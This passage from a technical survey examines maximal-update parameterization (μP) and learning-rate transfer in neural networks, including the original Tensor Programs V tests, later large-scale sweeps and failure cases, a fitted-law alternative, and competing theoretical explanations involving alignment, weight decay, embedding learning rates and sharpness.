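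The theorem applies only when a network's width far exceeds the number of training examples. Practical networks have enough *parameters* to fit the data, but their width is nearly always much smaller than the number of examples. Large language models are further from meeting this condition than any network in these tests.

Small corrections to the theory don't seem to be enough to fix its predictions. Some theorists let the kernel change during training but hold its higher-order counterparts fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that these counterparts also change significantly, and that models based on their initial values don't match the trained networks.

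The initial kernel still has some predictive value. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the kernel's alignment with different tasks can rank them by how hard they are for real networks to learn. But the kernel cannot be used to predict which features a network of ordinary width will learn, or how much those features will lower its error. That requires a theory in which representations change during training, as they do in the feature-learning limit behind maximal-update parameterization.

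## Maximal-update parameterization and the transfer of learning rates

In ordinary practice, the best learning rate for a small network is too high for a much wider one. Engineers can search again at each new size, but the largest models cost too much to train more than once. *Maximal-update parameterization* (μP), which is based on Yang and Hu's feature-learning limit, is a set of rules for changing each layer's initial weights and learning rate as a network gets wider. If the rules are right, the best settings for a small network are also close to the best for a large one, so engineers can tune the small network and reuse its settings for the large one. This is called *hyperparameter transfer*.

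Yang and Hu worked out the rules for plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which they wrote with a larger team from Microsoft and OpenAI, extends the rules to Adam and tests them on language models.

### Random sums and aligned sums

Each hidden unit sums $n$ products $w_ix_i$, where the $x_i$ are values of order 1 from the layer below. The initial weights are random, so most of these products cancel, and the usual weight size of $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the sum at order 1.

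The weight changes made by training do not cancel in this way. The gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $x_i$ times an error signal $\delta$, which is the same for all $n$ weights of the unit. A plain gradient step changes $w_i$ by $-\eta\delta x_i$, so on the same input the unit's value changes by

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (-\eta\delta x_i)\,x_i=-\eta\delta\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^2 .$$

Every term has the same sign, so the sum grows like $n$. The same is roughly true for similar inputs. Adam rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by about $\eta$, but it mostly keeps the signs, so the unit's value changes by about $\eta n$. With $\eta=0.001$, the change is about 1 at width 1,000 and about 10 at width 10,000. To keep the change at order 1, the hidden layers' learning rate has to shrink as $1/n$. If it shrinks more slowly, the values grow without bound as the network widens, and if it shrinks faster,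 the hidden layers stop learning. "Maximal" refers to this largest safe update.

The embedding and output layers need different rules. An embedding layer looks up $n$ numbers for each word without summing over the width, so its Adam learning rate can stay constant as $n$ grows. The output layer sums over $n$ hidden values, so its learning rate must shrink as $1/n$. Its initial weights must also be of size $1/n$, smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt n$, because training moves the hidden values in directions aligned with those weights.

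| Weights | Initial variance | Adam learning rate | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (and all biases) | constant | $\eta$ | $\eta n$ |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $\eta/n$ | $\eta$ |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $\eta/n$ | $\eta/n$ |

The *standard parameterization* (SP) uses a variance of $1/n$ for the output weights and the same learning rate for every layer. In practice, people using the maximal-update parameterization choose a base width $n_0$ and replace $n$ in the learning rates with $n/n_0$. If $n_0$ is 128, increasing the width to 8,192 divides the hidden and output learning rates by 64 and leaves the embedding learning rate unchanged.

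μP also requires a change to transformers, which compare words through the inner product of two lists of $d$ numbers, a "query" and a "key", and usually divide the result by $\sqrt d$. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ is right when the lists are uncorrelated, but training makes them correlated, so μP divides by $d$ instead.

### One step under the standard parameterization

The smallest example in *Tensor Programs V* is a linear network with one hidden layer and single-number inputs, $f(x)=(V\cdot U)\,x$. Under SP, the $n$ entries of $U$ have variance 1 and those of $V$ have variance $1/n$, so the output starts at order 1. A gradient step with learning rate 1 turns $V$ into $V+\theta U$ and $U$ into $U+\theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The output becomes

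$$f(x)=\left(V\cdot U+\theta\,U\cdot U+\theta\,V\cdot V+\theta^2\,U\cdot V\right)x .$$

The term $U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. If $\theta=0.1$ and $x=1$, one step changes the output by about 100 at width 1,000 and by about 1,000 at width 10,000.

Dividing the learning rate by $n$ for both layers stops the explosion, but then the first layer hardly affects what the network learns, because the change in $V$ contributes about $\theta$ to the output and the change in $U$ contributes only $\theta/n$. The same thing happens to the word embeddings in a wide transformer.

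Under μP, the entries of $V$ have variance $1/n^2$, and the learning rates are $1/n$ for $V$ and $n$ for $U$. The two middle terms become $\theta\,U\cdot U/n$ and $\theta n\,V\cdot V$, each about $\theta$, so both layers contribute equally and the output changes by about 0.2 at any large width.

### What the theory predicts

Let $\eta^*(n)$ be the base learning rate that gives the lowest final training loss at width $n$, with the depth, data, batch size and number of steps held fixed. The theory predicts that under μP, $\eta^*(n)$ converges to a constant as $n$ grows. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a blog post about the work, hypothesizes that if one plots loss against base learning rate for several widths, the curves should all reach their minimum at nearly the same learning rate.

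The theory does not give the value of $\eta^*$, so practitioners still have to measure it on a small network. It also does not determine how small that network can be. The informal derivation assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, which is not true of real language models. *Tensor Programs V* excludes dropout and weight decay from the prediction, because the right amount of regularization also depends on the amount of data.

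### The original tests

The simplest test used networks with two hidden layers and widths from 256 to 8,192, trained on CIFAR-10. Over this range, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under SP but did not shift under μP.

The larger tests tuned a small *proxy* model and copied its settings to a large target:

- For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, the team tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy, which cost about as much as training BERT-large once. The test loss was 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Copying settings without μP made training diverge.
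- For a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, they used a proxy with 40 million parameters, and tuning cost 7% as much as training the large model. The result beat the published 6.7-billion model on most tasks and was comparable to the published 13-billion one.

Neither result shows where the optimal learning rate is. The transferred rate could be several times too high or too low and still beat the published settings if those were worse. The team also disclosed two problems with the GPT-3 comparison. Their re-run of the original model used a different form of attention by mistake, and numerical problems forced them to train the μP model with 32-bit numbers, while the re-run used 16-bit.

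A smaller test on German–English translation compared transfer with tuning the target model directly. With the same computing budget, the team could try 64 settings on a proxy model a quarter as wide or five on the full model. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. When both methods tried the same number of settings, direct tuning was slightly better, but its lead seemed to vanish as that number increased.

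### Sweeps up to ten billion parameters

Testing whether the best learning rate stays the same as a model grows requires training the large model at several learning rates. Lingle (2024) did this in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer* for transformers with 24 layers, widths of 128, 512 and 2,048, and up to 1.2 billion parameters. Each run used 33 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

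The first sweep changed the learning rate in steps of four. The second, for SP only, used steps of two and extended the range until the loss stopped improving.

| Width | Best SP rate, steps of 4 | Best SP rate, steps of 2 | Lowest SP loss | Best μP base rate, steps of 4 | Lowest μP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | $2^{-6}$ | $2^{-6}$ | 3.706 | $2^{-6}$ | 3.695 |
| 512 | $2^{-8}$ | $2^{-7}$ | 2.961 | $2^{-6}$ | 2.953 |
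| 2,048 | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-12}$ | 2.574 | $2^{-6}$ | 2.511 |

In the first sweep, the best SP rate fell by a factor of four each time the width quadrupled. This looked like the $1/n$ rule for hidden layers, but $2^{-10}$ was the lowest rate tried, so the sweep could not have found a lower one. In the second sweep, the best rate fell by a factor of 2 and then by a factor of 32, so no single power of the width describes it. Scaling the best rate at width 128 by $1/n$ would have given a loss of 2.738 at width 2,048, well above the best SP result. Keeping the rate at $2^{-6}$ would have given 7.247, which means training had failed. Under μP, $2^{-6}$ was the best rate at all three widths.

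μP's lower loss may not be due to its learning-rate rules alone, because the SP models also had the usual attention scale and some extra trainable parameters.

Lingle then trained 12-layer μP models on 190 billion tokens, with widths from 128 to 8,192 and up to 10 billion parameters. When the learning rates tested were spaced by factors of four, $2^{-6}$ was best at every size, although the largest model had about 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. When they were spaced by factors of two, the best rate rose to $2^{-5}$ for the two largest models. This shift made little difference to the loss, which at 10 billion parameters was 2.167 with the transferred rate and 2.161 with the best rate.

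### Where transfer broke

Transfer also survived most of the changes that Lingle made to the 24-layer models, including a different learning-rate schedule, different nonlinear functions, and batches four times larger or smaller. It appeared to fail in these cases:

| Change | Best rate, width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable gains, one per entry | $2^{-4}$ | $2^{-4}$ | $2^{-8}$ |
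| Trainable gain, one per normalization layer | $2^{-4}$ | $2^{-4}$ | $2^{-6}$ |
| Usual attention scale | $2^{-8}$ | $2^{-6}$ | $2^{-6}$ |
| Standard weight decay | $2^{-8}$ | $2^{-6}$ | $2^{-6}$ |
| Lion optimizer | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-8}$ | $2^{-8}$ |

*Gains* are trainable multipliers in the layers that normalize a network's internal values. They are the clearest case of failed transfer, because the μP rules cover them and prescribe the same learning rate at every width. Copying the narrow model's rate to width 2,048 gave a loss of 2.605 instead of 2.553. Gains can easily be removed, since models without them did at least as well at that width.

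The failure with Lion, an alternative to Adam, was probably noise, as it disappeared when Lingle averaged three runs of the smallest model. The failure with the usual attention scale disappeared when Lingle also used 32-bit arithmetic. The failure with weight decay remained, but *Tensor Programs V* had excluded that case in advance. As a makeshift solution, Lingle left weight decay out when tuning the proxy. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues for transferring the "effective" learning rate, which depends on the learning rate and weight decay.

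Transfer still worked in these tests when the output weights started with the standard variance of $1/n$, so μP's rule for that variance was unnecessary. The relatively high learning rate that μP gives the embedding layer seems to matter a great deal. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) compares 16 variants and identifies it as the key difference from SP.

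Newer architectures give mixed evidence. People usually check a μP implementation by measuring how much each layer's values change during the first few steps, which should not depend on width. In *GQA-µP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key. The original μP rules passed this check, but the best learning rate still changed with the number of queries per key, $r$. Chickering, Wang and colleagues derived a correction that multiplies the learning rate of the key weights by $(1+\sqrt r)/2$. It largely restored transfer, but they advise caution because the results were noisy.

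*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It tested transformers, networks built from state-space blocks (which carry a running summary of the text), and mixtures of the two. State-space blocks fall outside the conditions of the μP theory, and the mixtures failed the usual check under every set of rules. But in each of the seven architectures, the best learning rate under the original μP rules was the same at widths 256, 512 and 1,024, while under SP it changed with width. Learning rates transferred less well under rules that other theorists had derived specifically for state-space blocks than under the original μP rules.

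### Depth, batch size and training time

The derivation covers only width, but larger models are usually deeper too, and they train on more data in larger batches.

A transformer is a stack of $L$ blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. This total grows like $\sqrt L$ if the contributions are random and like $L$ if they are aligned, so depth raises much the same problem as width. The proposed remedy multiplies each block's contribution by $m^{-\alpha}$, where $m$ is the factor by which depth has grown and $\alpha$ lies between ½ and 1. Nolan Dey and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$ for their 2025 method, CompleteP, after finding that transfer got worse at ½. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, extended CompleteP and found that both values worked. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized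 Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether settings transfer across depth.

To adjust the learning rate $\eta$ for batch size, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training with Adam as a random walk with a slight downhill drift. Over $T$ steps, the random part moves the weights by about $\eta\sqrt T$. If batches are $\kappa$ times larger, the same data lasts for only $T/\kappa$ steps, so $\eta$ has to rise by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ for the weights to move the same distance. In their experiments, the best learning rate transferred across batch sizes only with this correction.

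The rule for training time has a weaker basis. When they trained for $\kappa$ times as many steps at the same batch size, the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt\kappa$, so a run four times as long needs about half the learning rate. They offer a hypothesis for this, not a derivation, and warn that the result may depend on the cosine schedule they used to lower the learning rate. Earlier work had found exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size.

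With all these rules in place, they tuned a model of 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens and copied the settings to a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times as much computation. They did this once with settings shared by the whole network and once with separate settings for 13 types of component. In the small model, shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training as separate settings to reach the same loss. In the large model, the factor was only about 1.3. They don't know whether the advantage shrank because transfer was imperfect or because separate settings matter less in larger models.

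### A fitted law that beat transfer

The main rival to μP needs no theory. One trains small models at several learning rates, fits a formula to the best ones and extrapolates. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches on *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens, extrapolated the loss to 500 billion, and fitted

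$$\eta^*(N,D)=38.46\,N^{-0.222}\,D^{-0.351},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best learning rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. For transfer, they tuned a proxy of 2 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and applied μP together with extensions for depth, weight decay and training time.

They then trained two target models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens with each method. The larger model used 1.3 billion of its parameters for any one token. The fitted law gave better test scores throughout training at both sizes. They report final scores for the smaller model after a further 100 billion tokens of high-quality text. With the fitted law, it answered 43.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 42.2% with transfer. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart,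 the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

This is a serious negative result for the whole μP recipe at a realistic scale, but it doesn't show which part failed. Zhou and colleagues did not sweep learning rates on the target models for the full 500 billion tokens, so their comparison has the same weakness as the original BERT and GPT-3 tests. Their schedule kept the learning rate constant for most of training, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the rule for training time only with a cosine schedule. That rule may not be the main cause of the failure, though, because it lowers the learning rate by 37% when training grows from 200 to 500 billion tokens, compared with 27% under the fitted law.

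Zhou and colleagues suggest that modern architectures have already solved much of the problem that μP addresses. Their models normalize queries and keys before comparing them, and the attention values did not blow up with width under SP. Without this normalization, they blew up as *Tensor Programs V* describes. Tuning separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers and for the part that assigns tokens to sub-networks changed the loss by no more than 0.01 in the later part of a 120-billion-token run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also normalized queries and keys, but they did gain from separate settings. Their search covered more types of component and more hyperparameters, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

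Other work on mixture-of-experts models is more favourable to μP. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), settings from a model with 38 million active parameters gave stable training on longer runs, and losses competitive with those of ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) combines μP, used to go from small models to large ones, with an extrapolated law, used to go from short runs to long ones, because a direct search over 10 trillion tokens would take too much compute even for a small proxy.

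### Who uses it

Several developers have published models that they tuned with μP, and Chickering and colleagues say the largest has at least 13 billion parameters. Lingle lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and xAI's Grok-1 among the early adopters, but notes that Cerebras used μP only for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, not for its largest, which had 13 billion. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, reports transferring settings from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, and from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps, "with minimal adjustment". OpenAI researchers helped with the GPT-3 experiment in 2022, but this doesn't show that the company later used the method for its products.

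Other developers do not use maximal-update parameterization. DeepSeek published fitted laws for learning rate and batch size in 2024. Seo and colleagues report that companies building mixed transformer and state-space models, such as Nvidia with Nemotron-H, generally retune at each size. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) reports a test of the extended rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues on another kind of text generator, with 400 million parameters. The team treated one type of layer as an ordinary hidden layer because no existing theory covered it. The version without any width or depth rules performed best.

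## Why learning-rate transfer works, and whether the theory explains it

The rules of maximal-update parameterization (μP) come from a calculation that assumes the number of training steps stays fixed as the width $n$ goes to infinity, weight updates line up fully with the inputs they act on, and the training data is the same at every width. Large language models violate all three assumptions. Real runs take tens of thousands of steps at widths of a few thousand, and developers usually give larger models more data. If they keep the batch size and the number of tokens per parameter the same at every width, the number of steps grows like $n^2$.

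The best learning rate nevertheless often stays the same as models get wider. Either the theory's assumptions matter less than they seem to, or the rules work for some other reason.

### What alignment means

A hidden unit with weights $w$ and input $x$ computes $w\cdot x$, which has size $\alpha_w\lVert w\rVert\lVert x\rVert$. The *alignment* $\alpha_w$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, without its sign. If a training step changes the weights by $\Delta w$, then

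$$\frac{|\Delta w\cdot x|}{|w\cdot x|}=\frac{\alpha_{\Delta w}}{\alpha_w}\cdot\frac{\lVert\Delta w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

So the relative change in the unit's value is the relative change in its weights multiplied by the *alignment ratio* $\alpha_{\Delta w}/\alpha_w$.

Random weights have an alignment of about $1/\sqrt n$. A plain gradient step on a single example is a multiple of that example's input, so its alignment is 1, and the ratio is $\sqrt n$. Suppose a step changes the weights by 0.1%. At width 100 the ratio is 10, so the unit's value changes by 1%. At width 10,000 the ratio is 100, so the value changes by 10%. To keep the change at 1%, the wider network can change its weights by only 0.01%.

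For Adam, $\lVert\Delta w\rVert\approx\eta\sqrt n$, while a unit's initial weight vector has length about 1 at any width. With full alignment the relative change is therefore $\eta n$, which is why μP scales $\eta$ as $1/n$. If the alignment ratio did not depend on width, $\eta$ would have to shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. Going from width 1,024 to 16,384 would then require dividing the learning rate by 4, rather than by 16 as under full alignment.

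### Alignment in trained transformers

In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tracked alignment in transformers during training. They expressed it as an exponent on the width, where 0.5 means the terms in a unit's sum combine at random and 1 means they all add up without cancelling. In a model of width 4,096, the sum is 64 times as large as a typical term when the exponent is 0.5, about 780 times when it is 0.8, and 4,096 times when it is 1.

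Every layer started at 0.5, as expected with random weights. The blocks of ordinary hidden layers never went above 0.8. Under μP, the output layer briefly exceeded 0.9 early on, then was well below that for most of training. These figures describe the whole weight matrix, not just the updates, so they don't test the μP assumption directly, but they suggest the theory is too conservative.

Everett and colleagues then trained tens of thousands of models to see which learning rates worked. They compared four scalings: μP, the standard parameterization (SP), the one behind the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and a "mean-field" scaling that would be equivalent to μP with unlimited numerical precision. For each type of layer, they also tuned a constant multiplier at width 1,024 and reused it at all other widths. The table gives the test loss with Adam for the largest models, which had 26.8 billion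 parameters.

| Parameterization | One learning rate for all layers | Separate rates, full alignment | Separate rates, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.572 | 2.575 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.591 | 2.581 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.599 | 2.590 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.633 | 2.638 |

The best Adam result came from the standard parameterization, with a constant learning rate for the embedding layer and a rate proportional to $1/n$ in the other layers, where $n$ is the width. Under μP theory, this combination should fail because changes in the last hidden layer are assumed to align fully with the initial output weights, which would make the outputs grow without bound as width increases. The outputs did not do this, and a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the μP model with 26.8 billion. Learning rates also transferred across widths in other parameterizations. With the full-alignment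 exponents, the best base learning rate changed with width only as $n^{-0.05}$ for the standard parameterization, $n^{-0.02}$ for NTK and $n^{-0.06}$ for μP.

The last column is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The no-alignment exponents gave μP and NTK slightly better losses, but only because Everett and colleagues re-tuned the base rate at every width. The best base rate fell roughly as $n^{-0.6}$. Multiplied by the prescribed $1/\sqrt n$, it made the hidden layers' actual rate in the standard and μP models fall slightly faster than $1/n$. So μP's exponent for hidden layers was about right, even though the measured alignment did not support its derivation.

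A clearer exception came from a variant of Adam that multiplies each update by the size of the existing weights. With that optimizer, the no-alignment exponents gave the lowest loss in the study, 2.566 under the NTK scaling, compared with 2.667 for the full-alignment exponents.

### Weight decay and a hidden warmup

In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment of updates as well as weights in LLaMA-style language models. At the start of training, the alignment ratio was larger in wider networks, as μP requires. It soon fell to about 1 at every width and stayed there for most of training.

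Large batches help explain the drop. An update averages the gradients of all $B$ examples in a batch. An input's own gradient has a consistent effect on the unit's value for that input, and the other $B-1$ gradients interfere. If the inputs are random, each interfering term is smaller than the input's own contribution by a factor of $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, but together the terms add up to about $\sqrt B$ times one of them. Interference therefore dominates when the batch is much larger than the width. In a language model every token counts as an example, and these batches contained 1,048,576 tokens. At width 2,048, the interference would be about $\sqrt{1{,}048{,}576/2{,}048}\approx 23$ times as large as the input's own contribution.

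Early in training, the gradients of different examples are similar, which keeps the updates well aligned. The alignment of the weights can also change as their random starting values fade. The weights then become a sum of recent updates, so their alignment should approach that of the updates. Kosson and colleagues offer this last step as an intuition and don't prove it.

If the alignment ratio is 1 at every width, networks of different widths should make the same *relative* change to their weights at each step. But μP makes that change smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$ in a network $m$ times as wide. Weight decay can undo this. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. If updates point in random directions, each one adds $\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$ to the squared length of the weights $W$,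 and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. The two balance when

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

In a network 16 times as wide, μP divides the hidden layers' $\eta$ by 16. With *standard* weight decay, $\lambda$ stays the same, and the relative change ends up four times smaller, as μP prescribes. With *independent* weight decay, $\lambda$ rises by a factor of 16, so the product $\eta\lambda$ stays the same. The relative change therefore also stays the same once the weights reach this balance, despite μP's scaling.

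Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in runs of 20 billion tokens. This is a problem for the theory, because learning rates transfer better when weight decay overrides μP's prescription than when training follows it throughout.

Lingle's results fit this account. With standard weight decay, the best base learning rate rose with width, as expected if the wider networks' later updates were too small. The sweep up to 10 billion parameters also used weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.1, so its success isn't evidence for μP's rules alone.

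Learning-rate transfer partly works without weight decay, as it did for Everett and colleagues. Kosson and colleagues suggest this is because the weights then keep growing until most of their length comes from past updates. At that point, both the weights and the new updates are proportional to the learning rate, so the relative change in the weights hardly depends on it.

On this account, μP's remaining effect is to slow the start of training. In a network 16 times as wide, the first relative changes are 16 times smaller than they would be without μP, and the difference fades as the weights approach their balance. This amounts to extra *warmup*, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually.

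To test this, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling and tried to replace it with explicit warmup. Raising the learning rate linearly over the first 10% or 50% of training gave poor transfer. Adding a second factor that grew exponentially from $1/m$ to 1 gave good transfer, although it could require tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. ResNets trained on ImageNet did not need the extra warmup, but they also transferred better with independent weight decay than with standard weight decay.

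### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, located μP's advantage elsewhere. They began by defining what good transfer means, because anyone can make a fitted learning rate look constant by dividing out the fitted trend. They use three measures:

- **Predictability:** how closely a simple formula fits the loss across widths and learning rates.
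- **Robustness:** whether an error in the learning rate matters more or less as the network gets wider.
- **Final loss:** how much worse the parameterization is than the best alternative when extrapolated to infinite width.

Robustness comes down to one exponent. Suppose the best loss approaches its limit as $n^{-\alpha}$, the logarithm of the best learning rate approaches its own limit as $n^{-\beta}$, and the curvature of the loss around that best rate scales as $n^{\gamma}$. An error of size $n^{-\beta}$ then costs about $n^{\gamma-2\beta}$ in loss. Compared with the improvement still available from extra width, the cost scales as $n^{\kappa}$, with

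$$\kappa=\alpha-2\beta+\gamma.$$

If $\kappa$ is negative, a slightly wrong learning rate matters less and less.

SP with a $1/n$ learning rate for every layer differs from μP in four settings: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the attention scale. Kalra and Barkeshli trained transformers with all 16 combinations of these settings, at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps.

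SP's final loss was only slightly worse than μP's, and its $\kappa$ was also strongly negative. But SP training was unstable near the best learning rate, which made the loss curves noisy and the prediction error about three times as large. Giving the embedding layer a constant learning rate removed the instability, and SP then matched μP on all three measures. Giving μP a $1/n$ embedding rate brought the instability back.

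The remaining changes had mixed effects. The initial size of the output weights made a negligible difference in most cases. Training the normalization layers faster made SP less stable. The attention-scale results were confusing because transfer became fragile when either parameterization used the other's scale.

Timing also mattered. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed μP's embedding layer partway through training, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and earlier switches raised it more. When they sped up SP's embedding layer early on, the instability disappeared. They call the result counterintuitive and have no derivation of why slow learning in one layer should destabilize the rest. They ran each setting only once, on models of up to about a billion parameters.

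### Are both explanations right?

The two teams' findings could be compatible, because they removed different parts of μP. Kosson and colleagues removed the $1/n$ rule for the hidden and output layers and asked what could replace it. Kalra and Barkeshli kept that rule and asked what else μP needs. Hidden layers may need small steps early in training while the embedding layer needs large ones. Kalra and Barkeshli also scaled weight decay independently in all 16 combinations, so weight decay can't account for the differences between those combinations.

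Kalra and Barkeshli disagree with Kosson and colleagues about how central weight decay is to learning-rate transfer. In Kalra and Barkeshli's runs, the most stable parameterizations transferred reliably without weight decay, and adding it did not fix the unstable ones. At a fixed number of steps, weight decay made the loss easier to predict but raised the final loss. With 20 tokens per parameter, it no longer raised the final loss in most cases, but stronger weight decay pushed $\kappa$ towards zero and made transfer less robust. Kosson and colleagues' argument about growing weights can explain transfer without weight decay, but not the instability caused by an embedding layer that learns slowly.

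The embedding explanation seems to conflict with a result from Zhou and colleagues, who found that using a separate learning rate for each type of layer barely improved the loss. In their search, the best rate for each type was close to the best shared rate.

Two details reduce the conflict. First, Kalra and Barkeshli also found little difference in the best achievable loss. The embedding learning rate mainly affected how smooth and predictable the losses were, which a search for the lowest loss doesn't measure. Second, Zhou and colleagues tuned models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters at a constant ratio of width to depth. The parameter count then grows roughly as the cube of the width, so their largest model was only about 1.8 times as wide as their smallest, while Kalra and Barkeshli varied the width by a factor of 16. A problem that grows with width could easily go unnoticed over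 the smaller range.

Zhou and colleagues also report that Adam's updates had about the same typical size in every layer, and conclude that all layers were learning equally well. That doesn't follow if alignment matters, because updates of the same size can change the layers' outputs by very different amounts.

### Do real networks follow the limit anyway?

The best empirical defence of the theory is that wide networks trained under μP behave very similarly, even over many steps. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared loss curves, outputs for individual test examples, internal representations and attention patterns across widths. On CIFAR-5m, networks with as few as 128 channels matched much wider ones for a full pass over five million images. Matching required a width of about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000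 for transformers trained on Wikipedia articles.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks eventually fell behind wider ones, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. Averaging many narrow networks did not close the gap, so a narrow network is not just a noisy copy of a wide one. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues couldn't compute the infinite-width limit, so they used their widest network as a stand-in.

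This makes transfer more puzzling, because the best learning rate stops changing with width even though wider models still reach a lower loss. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that under μP the *sharpness*, the steepest curvature of the loss, followed nearly the same path during training at every width, even while the losses drifted apart. Under SP and the NTK scaling, sharpness differed between widths, and learning rates did not transfer.

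The connection is plausible because high curvature limits how large a step can be before training becomes unstable, but it is a correlation. Training can also push sharpness towards a level determined by the learning rate, so networks trained at the same rate may end up with the same sharpness for that reason alone.

### When the best learning rate settles first

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out what transfer requires. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate, so an error of $n^{-\beta}$ costs about $n^{-2\beta}$. If the best loss approaches its limit as $n^{-\alpha}$, the cost of transfer becomes negligible only when

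$$\beta>\alpha/2.$$

They proved that this is also the condition for tuning a small model to be a better use of computing power than tuning the large one directly. The condition is equivalent to $\kappa<0$ when the curvature doesn't change with width.

μP does not guarantee that the condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network under μP to decide whether points in 64 dimensions lie inside a ball. The best learning rate kept drifting with width, and the measured rates were close to $\beta=\alpha/2$, at which transfer has no advantage. In another artificial task, the best rate suddenly shifted at a width of 8,192. So transfer depends on the data as well as on the scaling rules.

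For language models, they propose that a few directions in weight space determine the best learning rate. In a small LLaMA-style model trained with Adam, they separated the 60 directions per weight matrix that changed the loss most from the rest of each update. These top directions produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions accounted for the advantage of wider models, but their contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. This would resolve the puzzle, although the evidence is qualitative.

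The pattern was weaker and transfer was worse with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update over many directions. Kosson and colleagues had suggested, without testing it, that Muon might make transfer easier because its updates should have a low, constant alignment.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves that the best learning rate for a linear network converges to a fixed value as the width grows, provided that the limiting loss has a single minimum. The proof uses the fact that after any number of gradient steps, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate $\eta$, whose coefficients also converge as the width grows.

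After one step the answer is explicit. With $L$ trained layers and one training example with input $x$ and target $y$, the output of a very wide network is

$$f(x)\approx \eta\,L\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d}\,y,$$

where $d$ is the input dimension. It equals $y$ when $\eta=d/(L\lVert x\rVert^2)$. If the entries of $x$ are of typical size 1, the best rate is $1/L$, or one third for three layers. The general μP theory never gives the rate itself. In simulations of a three-layer network, the best rate approached the predicted value at least as fast as the proven $1/\sqrt n$.

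Hayou also proved that the best rate shrinks to zero under SP, because the output weights start too large by a factor of $\sqrt n$. This probably doesn't explain SP's trouble in transformers, where Kalra and Barkeshli found that the initial size of those weights hardly mattered. They suggest that warmup compensates for the large initial weights.

Hayou's theorem assumes a fixed number of steps and fixed data. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) lets the number of steps $T$ grow with the width $n$, for a linear network with one trained matrix. If $T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, the extra loss from transferring the learning rate, relative to the loss gap between the finite and infinite-width networks, scales as $T/\sqrt n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. At width 10,000, $\sqrt n$ is 100, and a run of 50,000 steps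 gives a ratio of 500, so the theorem doesn't guarantee transfer there, though transfer may still work.

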